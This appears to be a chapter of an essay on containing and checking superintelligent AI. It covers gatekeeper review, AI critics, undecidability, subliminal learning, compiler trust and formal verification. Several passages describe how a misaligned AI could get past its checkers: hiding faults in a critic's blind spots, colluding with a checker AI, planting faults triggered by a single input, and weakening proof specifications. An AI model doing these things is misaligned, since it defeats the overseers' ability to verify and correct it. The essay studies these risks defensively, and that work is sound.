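An operator who does nothing outside the room also gets no use from the AI. One who acts on its answers is in Alice's position, except that the AI has no plan for what happens after the operator leaves the room. This is an important improvement because it removes the motive for deliberate harm outside. But the AI chose its answer to impress the operator and had no incentive to make it safe to carry out.

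### Why owners widen the channel

Under all of these designs, the owners give up some of the system's value, and they give up more as it improves. Suppose a gatekeeper can review 20 answers a day and the system could produce 1,000, so 980 go unused. If a new model makes each answer ten times as valuable, the owners lose ten times as much value, because the gatekeeper reads no faster than before. The owners could hire more gatekeepers, let the system send longer answers, or let it act without review, which is usually the cheapest option.

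According to *Superintelligence 15*, human supervision could be very slow if people had to understand every decision. The delay might be small compared with the value of avoiding a catastrophe and still leave well-supervised systems unable to compete with more autonomous ones. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that companies are already giving AI systems access to people's email, photos and calendars, which creates far more interactions than humans can monitor.

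Owners have some reason for caution, since a company whose AI poisoned a town's water would lose customers and face lawsuits. But these deterrents work best against failures that are frequent and small enough for the company to survive and learn from. With a rare catastrophe, the company gets the extra income immediately, while most of the harm would fall on other people. Owners can also widen the channel in small steps and cite the good results of each step to justify the next, although a misaligned system waiting for more access would produce the same results.

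A commenter on *Dreams of Friendliness* predicted that anyone who insisted on an oracle, an AI that only gives advice, would soon be overrun by robots from someone with a different strategy. Another replied that if AI researchers could cooperate on safety at all, they could agree to build only oracles as easily as they could agree on anything else. That may be true, but the agreement would become harder to keep as the oracles improved, because each owner would have more to gain by breaking it.

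## When checking an answer is easier than producing it

The plan of collecting many modest gains works only if people can check answers they could not have produced. Most people expect to be able to, because they do it often. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but a finished one takes a minute to check, by confirming that each row, column and box contains all the digits from 1 to 9. If everything a superintelligence wrote were this easy to check, a gatekeeper much less clever than the system could do the job.

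Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives examples of tasks that are easier to check than to do and tasks that aren't. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a website like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as computing it. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and testing a diet of nothing but bison and broccoli takes years, even though someone can propose it in a moment.

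In the website example, how easy it is to check the site depends on what "works" means. A visitor can quickly confirm that photo uploads work by uploading one and seeing it appear, but can't see whether the site also sends every password to a stranger.

Wei expects AI to solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify, because a system is much easier to train when developers can score its attempts. This is encouraging for gatekeepers, since AI should then be strongest where its answers are easiest to check. But a score covers only what developers measure. If they reward a system for building websites that work, it learns to keep passwords safe only if they also test for that.

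### One case or every case

Computer scientists have made the sudoku intuition precise. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class *NP* if every "yes" has a short piece of evidence, called a certificate, that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If the question is whether a sudoku has a solution, the certificate is the completed grid. The class *P* contains the problems a computer can solve quickly without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that some answers are quick to check but slow to find.

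The conjecture that P ≠ NP is weaker support for gatekeepers than it seems. By definition, NP contains only problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check, so we can't infer from the conjecture how many of the questions people care about are of that kind.

How easily an answer can be checked depends heavily on the form of the question. One line of arithmetic shows that 7 solves the equation x³ − 5x² − 9x − 35 = 0: 343 − 245 − 63 − 35 = 0. The claim that no *other* real number solves it covers infinitely many cases, which nobody can try one by one. "This plan contains nothing harmful" is the same type of claim, because one harmful consequence would refute it, but finding a harmless one would not confirm it. Even a finite number of cases can be too many to try. A device that accepts 100-bit inputs has about 10³⁰ possible inputs, and a computer testing a billion per second would need 40 trillion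 years to try them all.

A claim about every case can sometimes be easy to check. The left side of the equation equals (x − 7)(x² + 2x + 5), and x² + 2x + 5 equals (x + 1)² + 4, which is at least 4 for every real x. So 7 is the only real solution, and two lines of algebra are enough to rule out every other real number. This works because people understand polynomials very well. They rarely have an equally simple argument about what a new material or an economic policy will do.

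How easily an answer can be checked can depend on what the producer supplies with it. A computer can multiply two 500-digit prime numbers in an instant. Someone who sees only the product can quickly establish that it isn't prime, but nobody has published a fast way to tell whether it has exactly two prime factors or more. If the producer also supplies the two factors, the checker can easily multiply them and test that each is prime. Gatekeepers can therefore ask a system for evidence along with its answer, and the most powerful kind is a formal proof. But there may be no short, easily checked evidence that a harmless plan is harmless.

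### How much checking is enough?

The AI alignment researchers Paul Christiano and John Wentworth disagree about how far people can rely on checking. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) called Yudkowsky's claim that people can't check a pivotal output "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", because he finds checking far easier than producing in almost every field of research and development. For example, a mediocre researcher can recognize a good paper, and someone who could never build a computer chip can run one and measure its speed.

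Wentworth's main objection is that these examples involve no adversary. An adversary can choose what to submit, including work designed to exploit the checker's habits. The examples are also a biased sample, because people prefer to delegate work whose results they can judge. And ordinary reviewers don't have to catch every error. Wentworth expects that almost nobody would feel competent to review a scientific paper if missing an error carried a death sentence.

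Christiano replied that in that case nobody would feel competent to write one either. In his view, delegation requires only a meaningful chance of detecting cheating, even if checkers miss some attempts. Suppose reviewers catch 30 percent of sabotage attempts. A system that tries ten times has a 97 percent chance of getting caught at least once, after which its owners can shut it down or retrain it. This is a good answer if each successful act of sabotage does limited damage, but not if a single success is enough for a catastrophe, because the system has a 70 percent chance of succeeding on its first try.

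Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) argues that if a system has even one property that is both necessary for human survival and hard to verify, people can't safely delegate the job of making that system safe. His candidates include whether the system is strategically deceiving people, whether it builds another AI, and whether its concepts of "human" and "dead" extend to new situations in the same way as ours. An AI told to prevent deaths might agree with doctors about every patient in a hospital, yet count a person in a permanent coma as a success. Checking 99 other vital properties doesn't help with the hundredth. Most of the problems may even end up in the property that is hard to check, because people can get the easily checked ones from anyone.

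Some answers can't be checked because the person checking can't specify what makes an answer good, and more effort or computing power doesn't fix that. Wentworth gives the example of choosing the refrigerator that best serves his long-term values. He can't write a test for that because he doesn't know his own values well enough. Even if an AI gave him a proof that one refrigerator is best, he couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions about him were right.

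He also thinks most of the goods in his house have flaws he hasn't noticed, so the manufacturers have no reason to fix them. Two other alignment researchers, Rohin Shah and Mark Xu, objected that he had misdescribed Christiano's view. Christiano claims that checking is easier than producing, so an unnoticed flaw in a refrigerator counts against his claim only if building a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than noticing the flaw. Xu added that Christiano doesn't think delegation is generally easy. For instance, Christiano thinks hiring is hard because it is hard to tell whether somebody is good at their job.

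Christiano's claim that checking an answer is easier than producing it seems right, but it doesn't ensure that the gatekeeper can check a superintelligence's work. Checking one of its designs might take people a thousand years, far less than the million they would need to invent it themselves, but the design would still go unchecked.

### An argument about air conditioners

The two men also tested their intuitions on portable air conditioners. Many have a single hose that blows hot air out of the window, and warm air from outside then leaks into the room to replace it. A second hose can draw in outdoor air to carry the heat away, so less warm air leaks in. Wentworth thought one-hose machines were "stupidly inefficient" and that buyers would pay for a second hose if they recognized the problem. If he was right, most customers had missed a large flaw in a product sold in ordinary shops.

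*Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (Wentworth, 2022) describes a test of an air conditioner with and without a second hose, which Wentworth made out of cardboard. He measured the temperature with thermometers hung around the room. He and Christiano had each predicted how much the second hose would increase the difference between outdoor and indoor temperature. Wentworth's middle estimate was 100 percent, and Christiano's figure was 33 to 43 percent. Both were too high, as the actual increase was 10 percent with the fan on low and 19 percent with it on high.

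The main problem was probably the measure they had chosen. Even with the machine off, the room stayed 13.1°F cooler than the air outside, perhaps because the neighboring rooms were cool or because the room warmed up slowly. Much of the temperature difference therefore did not come from the air conditioner. Wentworth then compared each result with the room's temperature when the machine was off, and found that with the fan on high, one hose cooled the room by 2.6°F and two hoses by 5.1°F, which matched his original guess. He acknowledged that he had dropped the analysis he had committed to beforehand, and that readers should be suspicious of the new one.

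Christiano did not accept the new figure. He had found two errors in his own estimate, but they roughly canceled out, so he stood by it. A discussion of humidity then persuaded him to raise the estimate somewhat. Other readers questioned whether the one-hose machine was flawed, since it had made the room comfortable on a hot day. One found that only 3 of the 694 air conditioners at a large Dutch retailer had two hoses. People in a country with a few hot days a year may want a cheap machine even if it wastes electricity.

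This one informal experiment in one room can't show how often people misjudge things, but it does show that they can do so without an adversary misleading them. The physics was old, the machine had no goals, and two careful people had agreed in advance on what to measure. They still disagreed about the size of the effect, and their readers disagreed about whether it mattered.

But the episode also partly supports Christiano. A reader pointed out one of the considerations he had missed, and he could confirm it was right once he saw it. He expects his reasoning about AI to contain many similar gaps, and connects this with his view that checking an answer is easier than producing it.

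### Using AI systems to find the flaws

Christiano's strongest argument relies on this difference between finding a flaw and confirming one. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years. Then Percy Heawood produced a map on which Kempe's method failed, and anyone who worked through it could confirm the flaw in far less time than it had taken to find.

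People can therefore use AI systems as critics. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike argues for this with the example of a bug in a program. He finds it much easier to confirm the bug when told which line to look at and which input makes it fail than to discover it himself. The critic needn't be trustworthy to help prevent accidents, since the person checks each reported flaw and loses only some time on a false alarm.

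The usual objection is that confirming flaws doesn't show that none remain. Operators can keep asking the critic for flaws and fixing them, but eventually it finds no more. They then have to decide whether the answer is good or the critic has missed something, and unlike confirming a flaw, that requires trusting the critic.

Suppose, for illustration, that one answer in five contains a hidden fault and that an AI critic finds nine in ten of these faults. If the critic finds nothing in an answer, the chance that the answer is faulty falls from 20 percent to 2.4 percent. But suppose the system that wrote the answer knows the critic's blind spots and hides its faults there, so that the critic finds only one in ten. If the critic then finds nothing, the chance falls only to 18 percent.

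The critic might also find the fault and keep quiet. In point 35 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that secretly wants to fill the universe with staples and has to design tiny machines for people, while a different AI, which secretly wants paperclips, checks the design. Without knowing what the checker wants, the designer can commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets the design through. This bargain works only if the checker can verify the commitment, perhaps by reasoning about the designer's code, which humans can't do. In a simpler version, the designer hides in its design the program for a new superintelligence that will divide the universe between the two AIs. A superhuman checker would notice this offer even though its human employers wouldn't.

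*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that two misaligned AIs would probably ally against people, even without exotic bargains. It rejects the hope that, because the AIs have no loyalty to each other, one of them should prefer to betray the other in many situations, especially if people choose the circumstances.

Christiano thinks Yudkowsky's argument misses how developers would build a checker. They would train many versions and keep whichever raised the most convincing objections to other systems' proposals, rather than offer an AI a reward and hope that it preferred honesty. Training would therefore select against a version that stayed silent as part of a bargain with other AIs. He also expects early systems to be too messy to verify one another's commitments by reading code. For checking to fail, he says, the AIs would both have to cooperate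 and have to do so in a way that developers couldn't train away.

This is a reasonable answer for systems that people can still grade. This training rewards objections that convince human judges, so the checker gets practice at finding flaws that people can recognize when shown them. Nobody can reward it for reporting a flaw that no human would understand, or punish it for failing to report one. Point 35 concerns systems intelligent enough to have many such flaws to choose from. AI checkers therefore seem likely to extend the range of systems that people can supervise, perhaps by a long way, but probably not without limit.

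### No program can check every program

Even an honest checker has limits. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved under cryptographic assumptions that some models could produce harmful outputs that no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones. An older line of argument doesn't depend on such assumptions or on the checker's speed.

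In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program R and input D, whether running R on D would harm people. They called this hypothetical checker Harm(R, D).

Their proof uses Alan Turing's result from the 1930s that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will *halt* (eventually stop) or run forever. If such a decider existed, somebody could use it to write a contrary program, which takes the text of any program and runs the decider to check whether that program halts when given its own text as input. The contrary program then runs forever if the decider outputs yes, and stops if it outputs no. When given its own text, the contrary program halts exactly when the decider outputs that it won't, so the decider is wrong about at least one program.

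Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm checker would be a perfect halting decider in disguise:

1. Suppose that Harm exists.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which runs T on I in isolation, where it can't affect anyone, and afterwards does something that harms people.
3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful step only if T halts on I. So it harms people exactly when T halts.
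4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. The answer reveals whether T halts on I.
5. This would work for every T and I, which Turing proved impossible. So Harm can't exist.

The argument works without anyone running HaltHarm, because the checker only has to judge it. This kind of proof, called a *reduction*, shows that solving a new problem would also solve an old one known to be unsolvable.

The argument extends beyond harm. Under *Rice's theorem*, from 1953, no program can decide for every program whether it has a given behavioral property, as long as some programs have that property and others lack it. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, stresses that the theorem is about a program's behavior, not its text. A computer can check whether a program's description has at most 100 states just by counting them. Safety is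 a matter of behavior, so the theorem applies. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that the theorem also rules out a general test for whether a machine is superintelligent.

A more intelligent checker doesn't escape this limit, because it is still a program. Gumbau Mezquita adds that an AI capable of auditing a general AI would itself be a general AI. It would need its own auditor, which would need auditing too, and adding more levels never produces an unconditional guarantee.

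### Sending back what nobody can verify

The paper's title is a much stronger claim than its theorem. Rice's theorem applies to word processors as well as to superintelligences. People use word processors without a program that can judge all possible software, because they only need to know about the word processor they are using.

Alfonseca and colleagues' conclusion depends heavily on how they define containment. They count a machine as containable only if some strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm *and lets it act otherwise*. A guard who stops every harmful action but also some harmless ones doesn't meet this definition, though most people who want to contain an AI would be satisfied with one.

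Wentworth used the halting problem as an example where checking is harder than producing. Anyone can write a program that halts, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program does. Christiano answered that if he asked for a program that halts and couldn't tell whether the one he received would halt, he'd send it back. He compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile is so close to six inches that he would need special instruments to measure it, he can ask for a taller one.

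The theorem doesn't rule out a checker that never approves a harmful program but may answer "I can't tell". One such checker approves nothing. A slightly more useful one, for the halting problem, approves every program with no loops and no parts that call themselves. It rejects many programs that do halt, but every program it approves is certain to halt. Yampolskiy, who is pessimistic about controlling superintelligence, accepts that people can fully verify a simple program that plays tic-tac-toe. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, go further. They accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but argue that developers could build AIs entirely out of operations already proved to be aligned. They also want every such system to be guaranteed to halt.

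So the theorem doesn't show how much operators would lose by refusing everything they can't verify. Alfonseca and colleagues expect them to lose nearly everything. They say formal methods work for restricted programs such as train schedulers, but a superintelligence that could help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need the state of the whole world as its input. That may well be true, but it is a judgment about engineering and doesn't follow from the proof. Their argument is also about verifying the AI itself, while a gatekeeper may only need to check one answer, which might be possible even if nobody can verify the system that produced it.

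Real computers have finite memory, so in theory any question about them can be answered by trying every possibility. In practice there are too many to try, since a single kilobyte of memory can be in about 10²⁴⁶⁶ different states. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people could verify one fixed system at one moment, but proves that no general method can tell whether a system that passes today will still be safe after it rewrites itself. Operators could forbid the system to change itself, or check each new version from scratch. Both options make the system less useful, and each new check gives it another chance to get something harmful past the operators.

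### A preference hidden in numbers

Refusing doubtful answers protects people only if they know which answers to doubt. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that training an AI on a harmless-looking list of numbers can change its preferences, an effect called *subliminal learning*.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which researchers instructed a language model, the "teacher", to love owls and then had it produce data such as sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to owls and fine-tuned (further trained) another copy of the original model, the "student", on the remaining data. The student had never seen the instruction about owls, but when the researchers asked for its favorite animal, it chose owls 48 percentage points more often than it had before fine-tuning.

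Misalignment can spread the same way. Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher model to be broadly misaligned, and students trained on its number sequences became misaligned too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

Gisler and colleagues tested the same idea with ordinary English. Their teacher reworded sentences about subjects such as microscopes and software updates, and another AI discarded any version that wasn't faithful to the original. Students of a dolphin-loving teacher became 19.1 percentage points more likely to choose dolphins than students of a neutral teacher. When the teacher instead reworded sentences that insulted dolphins, such as by calling them vicious bullies, the students still became 18.1 points more likely to choose dolphins. For other animals, the increase ranged from 11.1 points for eagles down to about 2 for wolves, and the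 increase for owls was too uncertain to count.

A partial explanation comes from Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. Blank and colleagues measured how an instruction such as "you love cats" shifts a teacher's activations on average:

v = average of [activations with the instruction − activations with a neutral instruction].

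This shift, v, makes the model favor cats and, as a side effect specific to that model, slightly changes which digits it tends to write. A student that starts as a copy of the model can imitate those digits by shifting its own activations in nearly the same direction, which also makes it favor cats. When the researchers removed v from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, the students learned almost nothing about cats. A different model represents cats and digits in other ways, so training on the same numbers doesn't shift its activations in the same direction. This fits the observation that the effect passes mainly between copies of one model.

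The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depends on LoRA, a common, low-compute method of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. In their experiments with openly available models, the effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they retrained the whole model. Blank and colleagues likewise found it only with LoRA. Nief, Fu and colleagues found that the effect also depended on context. In one case, a student answered "wolf" 50.4 percent of the time when the test used the same opening instructions as its training, but only 12.9 percent without them, compared with 8.9 percent for the original model. They call subliminal learning an unstable channel for passing on behavior.

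The experiments show that reading an AI's output isn't enough to establish that it is safe. A gatekeeper could read every number on the list, correctly find nothing wrong, and approve it as training data for the next version of the same system. The harm would come from the match between the numbers and the model trained on them, which the gatekeeper couldn't detect by reading the numbers. None of the teachers was trying to influence a student, so the experiments don't show that an AI could use this effect on purpose. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced the data and testing that model directly for bad traits. Operators could also refuse to train any copy of a contained AI on its own output, even if the output looks harmless.

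## Code that cannot safely be run

People usually find out what a program does by running it, but if a misaligned AI has hidden something harmful in the code, the test itself may cause the harm.

The gatekeeper in the water-treatment example could run the new control program in a second box, connected to a simulated plant instead of real pumps. But the operators would then have to contain that program too, and again decide whether its output is safe to use.

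A program written by a contained AI is usually easier to contain than the AI itself. A program that controls pumps, for example, only needs to receive sensor readings and send pump settings, so its box can be far simpler than one for a general AI. But operators shouldn't judge how strong the box must be by how clever the program is. A short program may be unable to discover a flaw in the box, but the AI could have found one and written the program to exploit it. The program may also be a learning system, which can take only a few hundred lines of code. Its abilities would then depend on how much data and computing power it gets.

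Deciding whether to use the output is no easier than before. Even if the program runs the simulated plant perfectly, the town still has to decide whether to connect it to the real one, and more good results from a third box would leave the operators with the same decision. A program designed to cause harm only under particular conditions will pass any simulation that never produces them.

### How much testing can cover

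Suppose the program does harm for exactly one value of a 64-bit input. Eight sensors that each report a number from 0 to 255 produce 64 bits in a single reading. A computer that tests a billion readings a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

| Size of input | Possible inputs | Time at a billion tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 65,536 | less than a ten-thousandth of a second |
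| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | about 4 seconds |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | about 585 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²² years |

A million such computers could finish the 64-bit case in about five hours, so the test is possible with enough money. But if the program also stores the previous reading, its behavior can depend on 128 bits, and the same computers would take about 10¹⁶ years.

Testers usually try a sample of inputs instead. This works well for ordinary mistakes, because many of them affect a large number of inputs. If a fault appears in one reading in a million, three million random tests have a 95 percent chance of hitting it. But if it appears for a single value out of 2⁶⁴, a trillion random tests have about one chance in 18 million of hitting it. Honest programmers occasionally introduce a fault that narrow by accident, but a misaligned AI would have a reason to introduce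 one on purpose.

The tester also has to recognize the harm when it happens. Many automated tools look for crashes and similar failures, but a website can send every password to a stranger without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that these tools rarely detect logic bugs, in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work.

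### What the source code leaves out

A gatekeeper can read a program without running it. Reading can catch faults that testing misses, because a reader may notice a suspicious condition without knowing which input would satisfy it. But people normally read *source code*, the text that programmers write, while the computer runs machine instructions that another program, the *compiler*, produces from that text.

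In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed that a compromised compiler can add behavior that appears nowhere in a program's source code. Reading the compiler's own source code may not help, because an earlier compiler translated that too. Thompson concluded that scrutinizing source code, however closely, cannot protect people who run untrusted code, and that the same problem extends down to the hardware.

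A gatekeeper can avoid much of this danger by using a compiler that people wrote before the AI existed and have kept out of its reach. That will be harder if AI systems also write compilers and other tools.

People can also examine the machine instructions directly. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a computer-checked proof about the machine code of a complete Linux program for x86 processors, the type in many desktop computers and servers. The security firm Zellic believes it is the first published proof of its kind. Because the proof is about the finished machine code, it doesn't assume that the compiler was free of bugs. It still depends on a model of the processor, which may leave out physical faults like Rowhammer.

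### Review when output doubles

Reading code takes time, and AI has increased how much there is to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had set a goal of doubling their output with AI. The average number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, rose from 21.2 a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The developers' own use of AI accounts for roughly a 1.5-fold increase, and the researchers can't tell how much of the rest AI caused.

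The number of proposed changes tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. By these figures, the number of changes with no human review rose roughly ninefold.

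Even so, the share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

The reversal rate is reasonable evidence about ordinary errors, because many of them soon break something, and a developer reverses the change after a customer complains. A deliberate fault might do nothing until particular conditions arose, so nobody would have a reason to reverse it before then. Nothing suggests that this company's AI tools planted such faults, but the reversal rate could have been the same if they had.

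Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu expect checking to fall further behind AI output. They argue, as reported in Murray's *Seeing real value from AI*, that AI makes work cheap to produce but not to judge. They also worry that AI is taking over the entry-level work through which people learn to check, which would eventually leave fewer competent reviewers.

Computer security already has a backlog of this kind. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had used its models to find and report 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, and knew of fixes for 629, about 12 percent (Anthropic, 2026). Some reports may have been recent, and maintainers may have fixed some flaws without the company knowing. But Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026) also says that finding flaws is the easy part to scale up, and that the bottleneck is now confirming, prioritizing and repairing them.

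### Specification, proof and checker

Formal verification could spare people most of this reading. They start with a *specification*, an exact statement of what the program must do. An AI or a person then writes a *proof* that the program meets the specification for every input it covers. Finally, a small program called a *proof checker* confirms that each step follows from the rules.

People don't have to trust whoever wrote a proof if they can check it mechanically. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have humans review it. If the proof is nonsense, a proof checker rejects it and the AI has to try again. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, base a plan for controlling very capable AI on the fact that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood. They want computers to run only *proof-carrying code*,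 which comes with a proof that it meets its specification.

Until recently, formal verification was too expensive for most software. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of code. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, about 23 for each line of code.

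In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a formal methods company. It took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), and the proofs are 180 million lines long, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

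The project started from *fuzz tests*, which run a library on large numbers of generated inputs to find failures. The researchers turned each of 239 tests into a mathematical statement that the compiled program will exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and the checker in the proof system Rocq confirmed them. Claude also found and patched bugs, including some that had gone unnoticed for years.

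The number of possible inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of testing could cover a noticeable fraction of them. The proofs cover every input, so they rule out any fault that would crash one of these programs, even if only a single input would trigger it.

Comparing a few weeks with 20 person-years is partly misleading, because the seL4 team proved much more. Their proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires, while Claude's proofs show only that certain programs don't fail in certain ways. Claude's proofs also assume a simplified model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor running one thread at a time. As EconoTimes notes, they don't rule out other bugs in the libraries.

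A November project at Google DeepMind proved more demanding properties. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs about the machine code that implements Signal's message encryption, including proofs that it authenticates users and keeps the initial exchange of keys secret. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proofs depend on the specifications and a model of the processor's instructions, about 26,000 lines in total, which people have to trust. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need about 16 working years to read the proofs and a little over three weeks to read the trusted part.

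### A correct proof of the wrong property

Someone has to do that smaller amount of reading carefully, because a proof covers only what the specification requires. Suppose the water-treatment program measures contamination, c, and sets a dose of disinfectant, d(c), in milligrams per liter. The engineers are worried about overdosing, so they specify that

for every c, 0 ≤ d(c) ≤ 4.

The AI supplies a program that always sets the dose to 0. The proof takes one line, because 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 4. The checker correctly accepts it, and the town then drinks untreated water.

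The engineers could also require the dose to be at least the amount needed to make the water safe. This rules out the program that does nothing, as long as they have the right formula for that amount and the sensor works. But each new requirement prevents only a problem that somebody has thought of. The specification still covers only the dose, so a program that always sets a safe dose could delete the plant's records or send its passwords to a stranger. The engineers could forbid the program to do anything else, but to prove that it doesn't, they would need a model of everything else it could do.

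Weak specifications also arise without a hostile author. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the answer be at least 0, a program that always returns 0 passes, even for the list 5, 3, 7.

They also reproduced an existing method of getting a language model to write verified programs. On one set of simple coding problems, the verifier accepted 99.1 percent of the programs. But 94.7 percent of the accepted programs had no stated guarantee about their results, and only 1.9 percent had one tied to a separate specification. This was largely because of how the method set up the task, and a guarantee can be meaningful without referring to a separate specification. In a stricter system that required such a link, 11 to 15 percent of the verified programs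 still failed hidden tests, so verification did not ensure that a program did what the user wanted. Weak specifications may not explain all of those failures.

A badly chosen assumption can make a false claim provable. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe an AI that had to translate into formal language the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The AI's translation restricted x to whole numbers. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the statement applies to nothing and counts as true in logic. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an AI rewarded only for completing the proof has an incentive to weaken statements in this way.

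The natural remedy is for people to write or at least approve the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to keep control of this step, with AI helping to check that nothing is missing. That is realistic for encryption, where experts have spent decades working out what "secure" should mean, but much harder where nobody has an exact definition of what they want.

Some requirements also can't be expressed in the available languages. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, discusses properties that engineers can't express in TLA+, a formal language for describing how systems behave. Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, propose that an AI attach a checkable proof to each answer, and demonstrate the idea on tax calculations and rules for self-driving cars. But they explicitly don't address whether the specification is correct or the input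 is genuine, which in the water-treatment example means whether the engineers have the right formula and whether the sensor is working.

### Restricting what the AI may write

Operators can also restrict the form of the code to give a misaligned author fewer choices. One proposal is to require a *canonical form*, in which strict rules determine details such as names, the order of instructions and which of several equivalent constructions to use. If a program has 1,000 places where the author could choose between two equivalent versions, fixing those choices removes 1,000 bits of freedom. The hope is that very few of the valid ways to write a program exploit an obscure flaw in the compiler or hardware, so an author who can't choose among them will rarely be able to use one.

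Canonical code may run more slowly, because programmers often make code fast by arranging it for a particular machine. The rules also can't remove every choice about how to write a program, since no program can always tell whether two programs are equivalent, for the same reason that Rice's theorem holds. Nor do the rules stop harmful programs that are simple to write, such as the one that always sets the dose to 0, which is probably in canonical form already.

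Operators could instead accept only small components and check each one separately. Tegmark and Omohundro note that developers can often divide proof-carrying code into parts, each with its own proof. Small parts are also easier to test. If a component takes a 32-bit input and remembers nothing between uses, a computer can try every input in about four seconds.

But components that work correctly on their own can still do harm together, for example if one outputs a dose in milligrams and the next treats the number as grams. A hundred components have 4,950 pairs that could interact, and larger groups could interact too. People therefore have to decide how the parts fit together and specify what passes between them, which is a large part of designing the program. If they leave that to the AI to save time, they have to check the whole design again.

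The strictest rule is to reject any code that its readers don't plainly understand. This is Christiano's answer to the program that might not halt, applied to all software. It leaves the AI little room for obscure tricks, although readers can still misunderstand code that looks simple. It also discards good programs, including any whose speed comes from mathematics the readers can't follow. As with Alice's refusal to follow steps she can't explain, this loss grows as the system becomes more capable.

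A more permissive version of the rule requires people to understand a program's specification instead of its code. They would accept a program they couldn't follow if it came with a proof that it met that specification. They could then use a very fast sorting program without understanding how it works, because they can state exactly what it means to sort a list and set limits on what else the program may do.

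It would be much less useful for neural networks, which contain millions or billions of numbers that people can't read as instructions. Tegmark and Omohundro consider language models too messy inside for easy formal verification. They expect AI to discover useful methods and then rewrite them as ordinary code with proofs, so the powerful systems people run would generally not be neural networks. They acknowledge this is controversial. If many neural network capabilities can't be rewritten this way, operators who insist on proofs will have to do without them.

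## Designs that cannot safely be built

A town can test an AI's control program on a simulated water plant before connecting it to real pumps. But if the AI had designed a new chemical for cleaning the water, someone would have to make some before anyone could test it on anything real.

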